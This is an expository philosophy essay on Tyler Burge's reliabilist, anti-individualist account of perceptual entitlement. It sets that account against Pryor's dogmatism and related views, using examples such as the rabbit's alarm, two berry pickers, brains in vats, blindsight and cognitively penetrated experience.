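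The entitlement is the whole sequence in which light reaches the eyes, the visual system forms a perceptual state, and the person forms a belief, not just the visual experience. That sequence must be reliable in a suitable way, and it must work properly on the particular occasion, a point Burge says he got wrong in a note to his 2003 article. It must also belong to the believer's competence. Burge counts seeing through glasses as part of a person's competence, but excludes a truth-finding machine that a scientist has connected her to without her knowledge. Truetemp's secret thermometer presumably fails for the same reason.

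Fred Dretske also writes about entitlement, but he gives the demon's victim the same rights as you. On his view, people have a right to beliefs they can't resist, and she can't help believing in the screen any more than you can. This respects the intuition about her but gives up any connection between entitlement and truth. Burge won't give up that connection because of what he thinks warrant is for.

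### Why warrant cannot block knowledge

Burge explains warrant by what it contributes to knowledge, and he states three conditions. The first is that knowledge requires warrant. The second is that a warranted belief is knowledge if it is true, the believer's mind is not incoherent, she needs no further warrant, and she is not right by the kind of luck that Edmund Gettier described, in which someone with good grounds is right for an unrelated reason. Further warrant is needed when, for example, you draw from a bowl in which nine balls in ten are red. You have warrant to believe that the first ball will be red, but even if you are right, you do not know it.

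The third condition is that a belief's warrant can never be what prevents it from being knowledge. If a belief from a thoroughly unreliable competence could have warrant, it still could not be knowledge, even if it were true. Its warrant would then consist in its having been formed in a way that rules knowledge out, which Burge thinks impossible. He uses this argument against philosophers who equate warrant with blamelessness or with following good guidance. A person with a defective belief-forming competence may be beyond criticism and still be unable to know anything by using it.

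The argument is less decisive than Burge suggests. A warranted belief that is false isn't knowledge, but nobody takes its falsity to show that the warrant was defective. A critic could say the same about unreliability: the victim's belief is warranted, but it isn't knowledge because its source is unreliable. Burge can answer that falsity is a feature of one belief, whereas unreliability is a feature of the way the victim forms beliefs. If calling a belief warranted means approving of the way it was formed as a route to knowledge, then a warranted belief can occasionally be false, but a way of forming beliefs that never leads to knowledge can't provide warrant. This is a good answer if that is what warrant means. It won't persuade someone who thinks warrant depends on how sensibly a person responds to her experience, though Burge would say that this critic has changed the subject.

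### The rabbit and the angel

Burge's 2003 article, *Perceptual Entitlement*, combined anti-individualism with the demand for reliability. Silins, in *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, treats the resulting account as one of a family that emphasises the proper functioning of perceptual systems. As Silins describes it, a perceptual state provides entitlement only if states of its type are reliable in the normal environment. The normal environment is the one that explains how the state came to represent what it does, which need not be the usual one. If the state is reliable there and the remaining conditions hold, it provides entitlement in every environment, though other evidence can defeat that entitlement. For example, an animal would still be entitled to believe that there is food in front of it even if dust that looked just like food had replaced most of the food.

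A system can have a normal environment and still be unreliable in it. Burge's example is a rabbit that represents danger. The rabbit's state must have had some successes in the background to represent danger at all, but it can still be wrong most of the time. Some invented numbers show why natural selection might favour such a state. Suppose the rabbit loses 1 unit of energy by running needlessly and an average of 200 units by staying put when a fox is near. If p is the probability of a fox, the rabbit does better to run whenever 200p is greater than 1, that is, whenever p is above 0.005. If one alarming rustle in twenty comes from a fox, a rabbit that runs from all of them is wrong 95 per cent of the time but still far better off than one that ignores them.

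Natural selection favours what is useful, and accuracy is only sometimes useful. Speed or saving energy can matter more. Burge concludes that nothing in the nature of perception guarantees its reliability. He briefly claimed otherwise in 1997, "deplorably and without argument", as he now puts it.

Hamid Vahid objects that Burge's account does not allow for beliefs that come from a properly functioning perceptual system but lack warrant, as a correct account of perceptual warrant must. Altschul, Brueckner and Buford (2014), in *Vahid, Burge, and Perceptual Entitlement*, reply with numerous examples of such beliefs that are consistent with the account. The rabbit example suggests why the account can allow for them. The rabbit's alarm may work exactly as natural selection shaped it to work, but if the rabbit formed beliefs on that basis, it would not be entitled to believe that danger was near.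 Vahid's objection would succeed only if proper functioning were enough for entitlement, but Burge also requires reliability in the normal environment.

Burge requires more than that reliability. It must also be "grounded in the individuation and nature of the state". Roughly, it must come from the relations with the environment that make the state what it is. Silins describes a perceptual state that comes to represent a property through some genuine successes, but whose high reliability is due to a guardian angel, who often alters the world to match what the perceiver seems to see. Burge likewise excludes help from benevolent angels when he discusses whether a reliable clairvoyant would have warrant.

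Even if the angel had been at work throughout the history of the species, people's eyesight would not explain why their beliefs were true. His help would then be a regular part of the environment in which the visual state acquired its content, but he would still be changing the world to match that state. A person whose eyes produced visual states at random would therefore be right just as often. Burge requires a law-like pattern that connects the perceiver's competence with the things that make her beliefs true, and that connection is missing here because the angel produces the match.

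Silins suggests that a state's reliability must also help explain why the state keeps its content. On this reading, a state may provide no entitlement at first, because it is unreliable when it acquires its content, but may provide it later, once its successes help maintain that content.

### The eight-step argument

In 2020 Burge set out his reasons for privileging the normal environment in eight steps. In plainer words they are:

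1. Entitlement to a perceptual belief requires reliability in that type of belief, in the type of perceptual state behind it and in the systems that form them, because warrant must contribute to knowledge.
2. A belief has its entitlement because of its content and because a well-functioning competence formed or sustains it. It does not need support from other beliefs.
3. The reliability that entitlement requires is therefore a tendency of beliefs with that content, formed in that way, to be true.
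4. This tendency must not be accidental, because it has to explain how such beliefs contribute to knowledge. But it is not necessary either, since any type of perceptual belief that is reliable could have been unreliable.
5. What makes the tendency non-accidental is the pattern of relations with the environment that gave the belief its content.
6. No type of perceptual belief is reliable in all conditions, because perceivers have limited information and some conditions look just like others.
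7. Warranted perceptual beliefs are therefore unreliable in some possible conditions other than those that determined their content.
8. The only reliability that matters to entitlement is reliability in the conditions that explain the nature of the belief.

The first step depends on the claim that warrant can never block knowledge. The second keeps the shepherd's entitlement independent of her beliefs about valleys and coasts, so Burge cannot choose the environment by asking where she thinks she is. He also cannot simply choose the place where she now stands, because the entitlement attaches to a type of belief, and beliefs of that type can occur anywhere. By the fourth step, he is looking for something that connects the type with truth without making the connection inevitable. The environment that gave the type its content is an obvious candidate, because the type would not exist without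 it.

The crucial move is from the fifth step to the word "only" in the eighth. Suppose someone takes the rabbit to an island with so many foxes that its alarm is now right 90 per cent of the time. There is no angel on the island, and the alarm still responds to sounds that foxes make. Yet on Burge's view this new reliability does not count, at least until conditions on the island begin to sustain what the alarm represents. He can correctly say that the improvement is accidental relative to the nature of the state, because the state did not come to represent danger through life among so many foxes. But it is unclear why this kind of accident should matter to knowledge when the alarm is detecting foxes.

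Burge accepts that reliability outside the conditions that determine content can matter to some non-perceptual entitlements. He says, for example, that a newly discovered method of inductive reasoning may have to be reliable in conditions relevant to those of its discovery, even if it introduces no new content. He therefore needs a special reason to hold that such reliability doesn't matter to perceptual entitlement. Silins raises a related objection, that Burge has not ruled out other explanations of non-accidental reliability.

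### What history selects

In Burge's account, history affects reliability, the earlier R(s, D), in two ways. Past relations with the environment help determine what a visual state represents, and so which of its occurrences are correct. They also determine which distribution D to use, namely N, the range of cases in the normal environment and how often each kind occurs there. Entitlement requires R(s, N) to be high, but history alone does not make it high. In the invented example, the rabbit's alarm has a normal environment but scores only 0.05 in it. The Internet Encyclopedia describes the interactions behind entitlement as highly successful. This is true of states that provide entitlement, but a state can acquire its content with far less success.

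Whether a given competence scores well is an empirical question. Burge cites work showing that human vision, under ordinary conditions, is nearly as accurate as the eye's limits allow in several tasks. He adds that most perceptual states are, strictly speaking, slightly inaccurate. The relevant score is therefore the share of states that are approximately accurate, and scientists must decide how large an error to allow.

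Burge's "history" can be recent, because the normal environment includes the conditions that sustain a state's content as well as those that first established it. Long association with new conditions can also give a perceptual system new contents. Except in these ways, the perceiver's present surroundings make no difference to N. The shepherd therefore keeps her entitlement on the coast, provided her sight acquired its content in conditions like those of the valley. A neighbour who knows about the mirages should still use the figure of 0.40 when he decides whether to send a dog after an animal she reports, because he needs a forecast and her entitlement is an evaluation of her belief.

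### Same minds, different warrant

If reliability is contingent, two people might have the same perceptual states and differ in warrant. Burge turns this thought into a separate argument against internalism. His target is mentalism, in the form that warrant supervenes on, or cannot vary independently of, a person's psychological states and the relations among them. He excludes states such as knowing, which already require truth. The argument has four steps:

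1. Many individuals are entitled to many of their perceptual beliefs.
2. Such a belief has entitlement only if the way in which the believer forms or sustains it reliably leads to true beliefs of that type in the normal environment.
3. The same type of belief, in the same arrangement of psychological states and formed in the same way, might not have been reliable.
4. The whole arrangement could therefore stay the same while the belief lacked warrant.

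In two imaginary valleys, people's ancestors ate red berries, and the same type of visual state came to represent red. Red things cause 95% of the occurrences of that state in Ada's valley, but only 40% in Bea's, where the evening light makes brown berries look red. Ada and Bea each see a berry that looks red and believe that it is red. Both are young, neither has ever noticed a mistake, and their minds are alike in every respect. On Burge's account, Ada is entitled to her belief and Bea is not, even if Bea's berry is red or she has, by luck, only ever seen red ones.

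One could resist by denying that the two women have the same visual state. If brown berries cause the state so often in Bea's valley, perhaps it represents something broader there, such as being red or brown. Bea's state would then be accurate, and the women would differ in psychology as well as reliability. Burge needs content to survive a good deal of error. The rabbit example makes this plausible, but his requirement of some background success does not settle how much error is too much.

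An internalist is more likely to reject the second step. Bea's experience is exactly like Ada's, and she responds to it just as sensibly. The intuition in favour of the demon's victim applies to Bea too, but Burge cannot accommodate it in the same way, because Bea's sight is unreliable in the environment that gave it its content. He has to say the intuition is wrong about her. A defender of a present-state view can reasonably ask why it should then carry any weight in the victim's case.

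Burge's reply is partly historical. Philosophers from Descartes to the early twentieth century could combine internalism with a demand for reliability because they believed that something guaranteed a match between mind and world. For Descartes it was God, and idealists such as Berkeley held that the physical world depends on minds. Burge thinks that without such a guarantee, an internalist cannot explain why the states inside a person's head should help her know anything outside it. Internalists who drop the demand for reliability avoid the problem, but on his view they are no longer talking about warrant.

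### Moved into a simulation, born in one, or never connected

Suppose a person sees an apple, and a moment later someone moves her brain to a vat without her noticing. A computer continues the same experience. She still believes there is a round, red apple in front of her, but she is now wrong about almost everything she seems to see. Her belief is false, so it isn't knowledge, but Burge holds that she is still entitled to it. Her visual states represent shapes and colours because of past interactions with shapes and colours, and they were reliable in the environment where those interactions took place. Her eyesight should still be assessed in that environment, even though she has left it.

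A person born into a simulation has never seen an apple, but she can be entitled to the same belief. Her visual system may have evolved in an ordinary environment, and her ancestors' interactions with it would then have given her states their content. According to Burge, her states could also get their content if the scientists who run the simulation copied its stimuli from an ordinary environment, because the copying would causally connect her states with that environment. Her entitlement depends on whether her beliefs would be reliable there, even if she never visits it. On Wright's account of functions, a Renée whose ancestors had all lived under the demon has no normal conditions, but on Burge's account she could have them if the demon had taken his material from a world like ours.

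The remaining case is a brain in a vat with no connection, direct or indirect, to the properties that gave our perceptions their content. Burge says that this brain cannot share our perceptions or beliefs, so the question of whether it has our warrant for them does not arise. An internalist who asks us to imagine it believing, as we do, that there is an apple on the table has therefore described something impossible. Its states might represent something else, perhaps features of the machine that stimulates it, and whether it had any entitlement would then depend on how reliably they represented it.

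None of this helps a person find out which of these situations she is in, and Burge does not offer it as a refutation of scepticism. *Perceptual Entitlement, Reliabilism, and Scepticism* (2012) argues that philosophers who accept Burge's notion of entitlement still need a reason to reject sceptical scenarios, although his wider position can be used to build an argument against them.

Burge's treatment of the demon problem is hardest to defend where it distinguishes copied from unconnected stimuli. Suppose scientists assemble two identical brains from raw materials and feed them identical signals. The first brain's signals come from recordings made in an orchard. The second brain's signals come from a random-number generator and match the recordings by coincidence. On Burge's account, the first brain can be entitled to believe that it sees something round and red, while the second has no beliefs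 about roundness or redness. Anyone who finds it obvious that the two brains are equally warranted in the same beliefs must reject anti-individualism as well as Burge's account of warrant.

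## The dogmatist reply to Burge

On Burge's account, Ada is entitled to believe that her berry is red, but Bea is not entitled to the same belief about hers, because the same visual state is right 95 per cent of the time in Ada's valley and only 40 per cent of the time in Bea's. Many people would judge the two women equally justified, since neither has any reason to doubt what she sees.

In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000), James Pryor defended a view that supports this judgement, which he called dogmatism. On this view, when a person's experience represents something as so, the experience gives her justification for believing it, even if her eyesight is unreliable. This justification doesn't depend on her being justified in believing anything else. The name is a little misleading, because she would lose the justification if she learned that the evening light was distorting what she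 saw. Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism extends the idea beyond perception to whatever seems true in memory or on reflection. If something seems true to a person and nothing counts against it, she has at least some justification for believing it.

### Warrant without supporting beliefs

Burge and the dogmatists agree that perceptual warrant is basic, meaning it needs no support from other beliefs. The two-year-old's belief about her red ball, for example, is warranted without such support.

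Crispin Wright's *The Perils of Dogmatism* defends an opposing view, conservatism. Light outside a bedroom window may be evidence of a setting moon or of a car's headlights, depending on what the person in bed knows about the lunar cycle and the position of the room. Conservatives think that all perceptual evidence depends on background information in this way. The experience of a hand supports the belief that there is a hand only for someone who already has reason to accept that there is a material world and that her senses are a roughly reliable guide to it. Dogmatists require only that she have no reason to deny these things.

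A conservative can agree that the two-year-old needs no beliefs about her eyesight. Crispin Wright thinks that people may have a right to accept that their eyesight is reliable without doing anything to earn it. Silins therefore separates the weaker claim that perceptual warrant does not rely on any warranted background beliefs the perceiver actually has from the stronger claim that it does not rely even on her having warrant for background propositions, whether or not she believes them. The child's lack of concepts supports only the weaker claim, and Pryor needs the stronger one. Burge replies to Wright that a background warrant could make a belief warranted only if it played a role in the believer's psychology, as the content of some actual attitude. Much or all of humankind has no such attitude, so if perceptual beliefs needed a background warrant, those people would have no warranted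 perceptual beliefs.

A calculation that Burge takes from Roger White is a more serious objection to the stronger claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that before a walker looks at a berry, the probability is 0.6 that it is red, 0.1 that it is brown but will look red because of the light, and 0.3 that it is brown and will look brown. The berry looks red, which rules out the last possibility and raises the probability that it is red from 0.6 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. But the probability that the light is not deceiving her falls from 0.9 to the same 0.86. Whatever the figures, the experience cannot make her more confident that the berry is red than she should already have been that the light would not deceive her. White concludes that she needs independent grounds for dismissing the possibility that the light is deceiving her.

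The calculation doesn't show that she needs a belief about the light. As Burge notes, psychologists assign probabilities to states of the visual system without supposing that the perceiver has formed or controls them. Still, something must keep the probability of a trick low, and a dogmatist who wants the stronger claim has to explain why this is not prior warrant.

Crispin Wright points out that Pryor uses "dogmatism" broadly enough to include even reliabilism, because reliabilism lets perception provide warrant without additional information. Burge objects to Pryor's own version of dogmatism, in which the experience itself provides the justification.

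### What basic warrant leaves open

In his 2003 article, Burge drew a conclusion about reliability from the claim that perceptual warrant is basic. As Silins reconstructs the argument, if background beliefs do not supply the warrant, the perceptual state must supply it through its own nature. Only reliability could explain how its nature does this. Perceptual states therefore provide warrant only if their reliability comes from their nature and is not incidental.

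Silins replies that calling warrant basic only rules out some sources for it. When the shepherd moves from the clear valley to a coast full of mirages, someone who measures reliability in the believer's present surroundings would say that she loses her warrant. A dogmatist would say that she keeps it because distant animals still look the same to her, and Burge says that she keeps it because of her history in the valley. None of these explanations depends on her beliefs about her eyesight, so all three are consistent with basic warrant. Goldman, Pryor and Huemer all accept that perceptual warrant is basic, though they disagree about reliability.

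This is a good objection to Burge's 2003 argument, but in 2020 Burge gives another, which rests the need for reliability on the principle that warrant can never block knowledge. Silins expressly sets aside whether warrant requires reliability at all. A dogmatist has to answer that question, and therefore has to challenge Burge's principle.

### Reliable by nature

Burge also argued in 2003 that anti-individualism best explains how the reliability of a perceptual state could be more than an accident. Such an argument fails if another explanation is just as good. Silins describes two rival explanations to challenge Burge, but does not offer them as his own account.

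One claim is that perceptual states are essentially reliable, wherever they occur. This cannot be true of each state separately, because a person can represent a shade of blue that nobody has ever encountered, and any shade could have been that shade. If warrant for a colour belief required the corresponding state to be essentially reliable, nobody would have warrant for any colour belief.

Silins therefore applies the requirement to the whole network of colour states. Suppose that ten of these states occur equally often. Nine are right 90 per cent of the time, and the tenth, which represents the missing shade, is always wrong. The network is then right 81 per cent of the time. If colour states can exist only in such a network, or in one that used to be reliable, all ten can provide warrant. Burge's requirement seems stricter, because he applies it to each type of state in its normal environment,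 where the tenth is never right. He could answer that a state representing the missing shade is usually caused by a neighbouring shade and is therefore approximately accurate, which is all he requires of perception.

Burge rejected essential reliability altogether in 2020. If natural selection can preserve a single state that is usually wrong, like the rabbit's alarm, he saw nothing to stop it from preserving a range of unreliable colour states, or even an entire unreliable perceptual system. He didn't claim that any actual system is like this. He also pointed out, in reply to Ernest Sosa, that having an ability is different from exercising it reliably, since someone can know how to play the piano or basketball and still play erratically.

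He complains that Silins gives no argument for essential reliability. This partly misses the point, because Silins needed only a rival that Burge had not excluded. The appeal to evolution is a better answer, but it doesn't settle the matter. Both sides agree that colour states need some history of success to represent colours. A defender of essential reliability thinks they need a great deal, and can say that a range of states that had always been mostly wrong would represent something other than colour. The rabbit's alarm is not a counterexample, because it is a single state and the rabbit's other states may be accurate. The disagreement is about how much past accuracy a state needs to have the content it does, and it would remain even if everyone meant the same thing by "warrant".

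### Seeing that something is so

The other rival depends on the difference between seeing and seeming to see. A person can see that a berry is red only if it is red, and philosophers call states like this factive. If only *seeing* that the berry is red gives a person perceptual warrant to believe it, the state that provides the warrant is right in every environment. Its reliability is no accident, and the explanation for this doesn't depend on how the state acquired its content. Silins cites John McDowell, for example, as holding such a view.

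The drawback of factivism is that someone taken in by odd lighting has no perceptual warrant at all. Silins rejects factivism for the usual internalist reasons, but doubts that Burge can do so. Burge cannot simply argue that being taken in feels just like seeing, because he holds that a hallucination caused by a malfunction gives no entitlement, however lifelike it is.

Burge replies that factive states are reliable only by definition. If we describe the bird classifier's process as "correctly labelling a photograph", it has a reliability of 1 at the feeder, in the wood and everywhere else, but only because the description leaves out the errors. Burge holds that warrant concerns how well a fallible capacity uses the information available to it, so it has to allow for mistakes that come from missing information rather than from a defect.

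A factivist can object that this assumes what is in dispute. As Silins points out, someone can deny that perceptual mistakes are ever warranted while allowing that mistakes in inductive reasoning sometimes are. Burge has a stronger argument from psychology, which sorts perceptual states into kinds that can be accurate on one occasion and inaccurate on another. If these kinds matter to warrant, then someone who sees that the berry is red has successfully used a fallible capacity, and we still need to ask how often that capacity succeeds. Whether these kinds do matter to warrant is again a substantive question.

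### Can a belief be its own support?

Reliability alone is a poor guide to what an experience can justify. Experiences of red reliably correlate with certain events in the brain, yet nobody gains warrant for beliefs about those events just by seeing red. Burge can explain this because he connects warrant with what a perceptual state represents.

Silins thinks this solution creates a new problem. Ada's belief that the berry is red inherits part of the content of her perceptual state and owes its nature to the same relations with the environment, so it should be reliable in the same non-accidental way. If that kind of reliability enables her perceptual state to provide warrant, her belief should provide warrant for itself, and she could support a belief merely by holding it. Burge cannot avoid this result by saying that a perceptual state, unlike a hope, is supposed to fit the world, because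 a belief is supposed to fit the world too. If he replied that beliefs give themselves a little warrant, he would have to explain why perceptual states give them more.

Factivists avoid the problem because believing that a berry is red is different from seeing that it is. Dogmatists can avoid it because what it is like to see red differs from what it is like to believe that something is red.

We can piece together a reply from Burge's 2020 account. He says that perceptual beliefs are not reasons for themselves, but this only denies the unwelcome conclusion. His more helpful claim is that an entitlement is the whole sequence that leads from the senses to the belief. A comparison with mathematics shows why the belief's content isn't enough. A belief in a mathematical truth cannot be false, yet someone who accepts it on a whim has no warrant for it. If Ada came to believe on a whim that the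 berry was red, her belief would likewise have the right content but would not have been formed in the right way. Her actual belief is the last stage of a suitable sequence, and it cannot replace the earlier stages that connect it with the berry.

This reply seems adequate, and it requires both the content and the particular belief to have a suitable history.

It is less clear that conscious character provides a better explanation. Seeing differs from believing in many ways (on Burge's view, for example, perceptual states lack propositional structure), so pointing to a feature that beliefs lack explains little unless we know why that feature provides warrant. Burge calls the claim that conscious character provides warrant "hocus pocus" and complains that nobody has explained how it could. Silins gives reasons to look for such an explanation but defers the task.

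### Does justification have to lead to knowledge?

Burge's most important objection to dogmatism concerns beliefs like Bea's. He grants that it may be "apt", in Pryor's word, for someone to believe what her experience represents, and that aptness is a good of some kind. But he denies that aptness is warrant, because a belief formed in an apt but unreliable way cannot be knowledge. He also criticises Pryor's suggestion, in a 2004 article, that a justified belief is one likely to be true *for* the believer. If this means only that she thinks it likely, a madman's beliefs could qualify, but if it means something more objective, Pryor needs to explain what.

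The dogmatist's best reply is to deny that justification has to lead to knowledge in Burge's sense. It may instead concern how well a belief fits what the person has to go on. Silins describes warrant roughly as what makes a belief rationally permissible, whereas Burge thinks it also gives the belief solid support.

Suppose that Cal lives in Bea's valley and sees a berry that looks red to him. He believes, on a whim, that it contains a stone, and 40 per cent of the berries that look red to him do contain one. Bea believes that a similar berry is red, and 40 per cent of the berries that look red to her are red. Their beliefs have equally unreliable sources, but hers is clearly more reasonable. The dogmatist can explain why, because only Bea believes what her experience represents.

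Burge can also explain Bea's advantage, without appealing to consciousness. He holds that a transition from perception to belief has the function of preserving accuracy. Bea's belief is true whenever the perception behind it is accurate, so in Goldman's terms her transition has a conditional reliability of 1. Cal's belief is true only 40 per cent of the time even when his perception is accurate, assuming that a berry's colour is unrelated to whether it contains a stone. But this explanation also shows how limited Bea's advantage is, since she resembles Ana, who did her arithmetic correctly after guessing the number of rows.

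Part of the dispute over Bea is therefore about a word. Both sides can agree that she responds sensibly to her experience, that its source is unreliable, and that she doesn't know the berry is red, even if it is. If Pryor uses "justification" for the sensible response and Burge uses "warrant" for a suitable route to knowledge, what they say about her may be compatible. Burge has the better claim to the word if warrant is what knowledge requires. But knowledge may require both a sensible response and a reliable source, in which case each has described part of what Bea would need.

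The same difference affects how they treat irrational beliefs. Suppose Ada becomes convinced, for no good reason, that she is a brain in a vat. According to Burge, Pryor would say this conviction undermines her justification for believing that there is a red berry in front of her. Burge thinks her entitlement survives, because her eyesight works as well as before and the new belief, having no warrant, cannot defeat that entitlement. He faults the new belief and the incoherence of holding both, and allows that she may lose her knowledge. Pryor's verdict is plausible if we are assessing Ada's whole state of mind, and Burge's is plausible if we are assessing how she formed the belief about the berry.

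### Reliable sight without experience

People with blindsight have damage to the visual areas of the brain and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they may be right about the direction or orientation of an object there. Some can reach for the object with their fingers opened to fit it. Burge cites studies of this grasping as evidence of unconscious perception, against Ian Phillips, who doubts that it exists.

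Ordinary blindsight is a poor test of whether warrant requires experience, because the patients are not very reliable and take themselves to be guessing. A better test is an imaginary young girl, Nell, who has no visual experiences but identifies the shapes around her as quickly and confidently as a sighted child, and is right 95 per cent of the time. Her perceptual states acquired their content in the usual way, and she has never had reason to doubt them. The verdicts on Nell and the two berry pickers follow.

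| Person | Reliability in the normal environment | Conscious visual experience | Entitlement, on Burge's account | Justification from visual experience, on Pryor's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nell | 0.95 | No | Yes | No |
| Bea | 0.40 | Yes | No | Yes |

Silins noticed in 2012 that Burge's account has this consequence for someone like Nell. One could avoid it by treating the absence of visual consciousness as a defeater, but nothing in the account suggests this. In 2020 Burge accepted the consequence and went further, claiming that such a perceiver's judgements would be knowledge.

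John Campbell disagrees. He holds that a person can have a thought about "that cube" only if she consciously attends to the cube, and that someone like Nell would be guessing. In his example, you mention "that woman" to me at a crowded dinner, where I am aware only of a sea of faces. You ask me to point to her, and to my surprise I point correctly. I can even guess what she is wearing. Campbell says I still don't know whom you mean until I look and single her out.

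Burge answers that confident judgements based on good information are not guesses. He also has a better explanation of what goes wrong at the dinner, which is that I can't track which woman you are thinking about unless you give me some cue. A perceiver like Nell, by contrast, has a working visual system that tracks the objects around her. Her lack of consciousness is not the only difference between her and someone who knows, so Campbell's story doesn't show that consciousness is what matters.

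A phenomenal conservative could also reply that Nell may be justified after all, if it can *seem* to her that there is a cube in front of her without her having any visual sensation. But an appearance with no sensory character is hard to distinguish from a confident belief. The more alike the two are, the harder it is to explain why the appearance can justify the belief when the belief cannot justify itself. That difficulty would weaken the main advantage that Silins claims for views that emphasise consciousness.

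Nell's case favours Burge, at least if the question is about knowledge. When she judges that there is a cube on the floor and reaches for it, she seems to know that it is there. A dogmatist may deny this, perhaps because Nell's conviction is as mysterious to her as Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature are to him. But Truetemp, unlike Nell, has evidence that people cannot do what he does. A dogmatist could instead concede that Nell knows and say that her knowledge needs no justification from experience. That would leave Burge free to explain perceptual knowledge without consciousness. Distinguishing two senses of "warrant" does not settle the substantive question of whether Nell knows.

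### Vivid experience without reliability

Bea has the experience that Nell lacks. However vivid and detailed that experience is, her eyesight is still right only 40 per cent of the time about what is red. Burge accepts that consciousness improves the accuracy of human perception, but he does not think it could make an unreliable state provide warrant. Some perceptual states also contain signs of trouble, such as a colour that appears unstable in tricky light, and Burge takes this as further evidence that perceptual states do not support belief merely by their nature. A dogmatist can treat such signs as defeaters, but Bea's experience contains none.

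The dogmatist's verdict is more appealing here than it was with Nell. If Bea refused to believe that the berry was red, we would want to know why, and she would have no reason to give. Burge responds that warrant need not offer guidance, since people form perceptual beliefs before they can follow any advice. That is true of Bea's first, automatic belief, but it is less helpful when she stops to reconsider, because she must then use the evidence she has, which does not include her reliability.

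She cannot find out how reliable she is just by paying closer attention to how things look. Suppose she examines 20 berries that look red. Each time, she notes that the berry looks red, believes it is red, and records a success for her eyesight. She ends with 20 successes, although only about eight of the berries are likely to be red. Critics of basic warrant, including White and Stewart Cohen, argue that anyone who allows her to trust her eyes without prior evidence of their reliability must accept this reasoning. Burge replies that it is a bad induction however her beliefs get their warrant, just as it would be if she listed her beliefs about city populations and gave herself a mark for each. The procedure guarantees a perfect score, so the score is no evidence of reliability. If he is right, the objection fails against dogmatists as well.

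Only Burge can accept the following shorter argument. Ada believes that her berry is red, and her belief is warranted. Warranted perceptual beliefs come from reliable processes, so hers does too. Burge thinks that this kind of reasoning can justify its conclusion, although it provides no evidence that would satisfy a doubter. Bea could reason in the same way without realising that her belief isn't warranted. A dogmatist thinks that both women have justified beliefs, but can't infer from this that either has reliable eyesight.

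Crispin Wright distinguishes having a warrant from being in a position to claim one. To claim an entitlement in Burge's sense, Ada would need some assurance that her eyesight is reliable, even if it is in fact reliable. The dogmatist's warrant seems easier to claim, because she can tell by reflection what her experience is like and whether she has any reason to doubt it. But even if she could claim it, she would know no more about how often she is right.

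For that, she needs an independent check. Suppose each woman picks 20 berries that look red to her in the evening and examines them again at noon, when her colour vision is accurate. Ada should find that about 19 are red, and Bea about eight. On either account, Bea should then stop trusting the colours she sees in the evening. A dogmatist would say the check has defeated a justification she had, whereas on Burge's account she never had the entitlement.

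## Learned expertise, wishful seeing and clairvoyance

Ada and Bea have the same experience of a red berry but differ in how often it is right. Two people can also have the same experience for different reasons. In a 2005 example from the philosopher Peter Markie, an expert prospector and a novice look at a nugget in a pan. It looks like gold to the expert because he has learned to recognise gold on sight, and to the novice because he badly wants gold. It is gold, so both men are right. Markie thinks that wishful thinking cannot justify the novice's belief in the way that training justifies the expert's.

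Dogmatists have to disagree. As *Dogmatism and the Epistemology of Covert Selection* explains, they think an experience's causal history doesn't matter if the believer is unaware of it. On their view, both men have some justification for believing that the nugget is gold, though the novice may lose his if he remembers how little he knows about gold.

A simple reliabilist asks only whether the process behind a belief is reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 yellowish pebbles in the river are gold. Nine of those ten look like gold to the expert, and so does one of the other 90. All 100 look like gold to the novice. When a pebble looks like gold to him, the expert is right nine times in ten and the novice one time in ten, so only the expert's belief is justified. This verdict depends on treating the two men's processes as different types. If the relevant type were "judging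 a pebble by its looks", the two men together would be right 19 times in 110, and neither belief would be justified.

Someone who holds a historical view also asks how each man came to see pebbles as he does. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification*, the expert started by deliberately applying a list of rules for identifying gold, and after long practice he could "just see" it. The novice learned nothing from his craving for gold. The historical and reliabilist views give the same verdict, so the example challenges dogmatism but doesn't show whether the novice's problem is his unreliability or the craving that causes it.

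### What training changes

The example also assumes that the nugget looks the same to both men, but it is not obvious that an expert and a novice ever share an experience. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, studied people who specialise in birds, cars or dogs, and propose that experts recognise things in their field at a more specific level than novices do. A birdwatcher, for instance, may recognise a robin straight away, while a novice recognises only a bird.

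That change could come about in several ways. Susanna Siegel describes a person who learns what pine trees look like and afterwards fixes her eyes on the shapes of their leaves. A novice who looked in the same places would have the same experience, so training has changed only where the trained person looks. Training might instead change how things look to someone already looking in the right place. An X-ray may look different to a radiologist, who then gets information from it that an untrained person would miss, such as whether there is a tumour.

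A person can also learn to make the right judgement without any change in experience. In an example from *Forming Impressions*, a novice sees a bird with an orange breast and grey underparts, and an expert sees an American robin. When the expert points out the black head and the white ring around the eye, the novice agrees that it is an American robin, but his experience still doesn't represent it as one. Recognising things at a more specific level is compatible with each of these explanations, because a person who names the species at once may be reporting either how the bird looks or a very quick judgement.

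The philosopher Ransom asks whether experts' perceptual beliefs have a different kind of justification from novices' or are just more reliable. Burge's account allows for expert knowledge in either case. He thinks a belief such as "that is an X-ray machine", formed from current perception, is not strictly a perceptual belief, but its warrant can still be enough for knowledge if the belief is true and nothing interferes. The same could hold for the expert's belief about the nugget. The answer matters more for a dogmatist. If the expert notices a particular lustre and the novice doesn't, their present experiences differ, and a dogmatist can explain the expert's advantage without mentioning his training. Markie's example threatens dogmatism only if we suppose, as in the rest of the argument, that the two experiences are alike.

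### Jill's belief and Jack's face

Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, argues that an experience can lose its power to justify belief because of what caused it. In her main example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, this belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes that as confirmation. *1. An epistemic puzzle* describes a version in which a groundless fear has the same effect, though anyone else would see that Jack's expression is neutral.

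Philosophers call this kind of influence cognitive penetration. A belief, fear, desire or mood changes what a person's experience represents, even though she looks at and attends to the same things in the same conditions. Siegel excludes cases in which she merely looks elsewhere.

Before the meeting, Jill should have suspended judgement. If dogmatism is true, she becomes justified as soon as she sees Jack, unless she has a reason for doubt. Siegel finds this implausible and compares it to a circle of gossip, in which Jill tells Jack a rumour and he forgets who told him and later repeats it to her. Jill should hardly count his report as further evidence. When she sees Jack, she is similarly "checking [her] beliefs against [her] beliefs", although experience is supposed to let people check their beliefs against the world.

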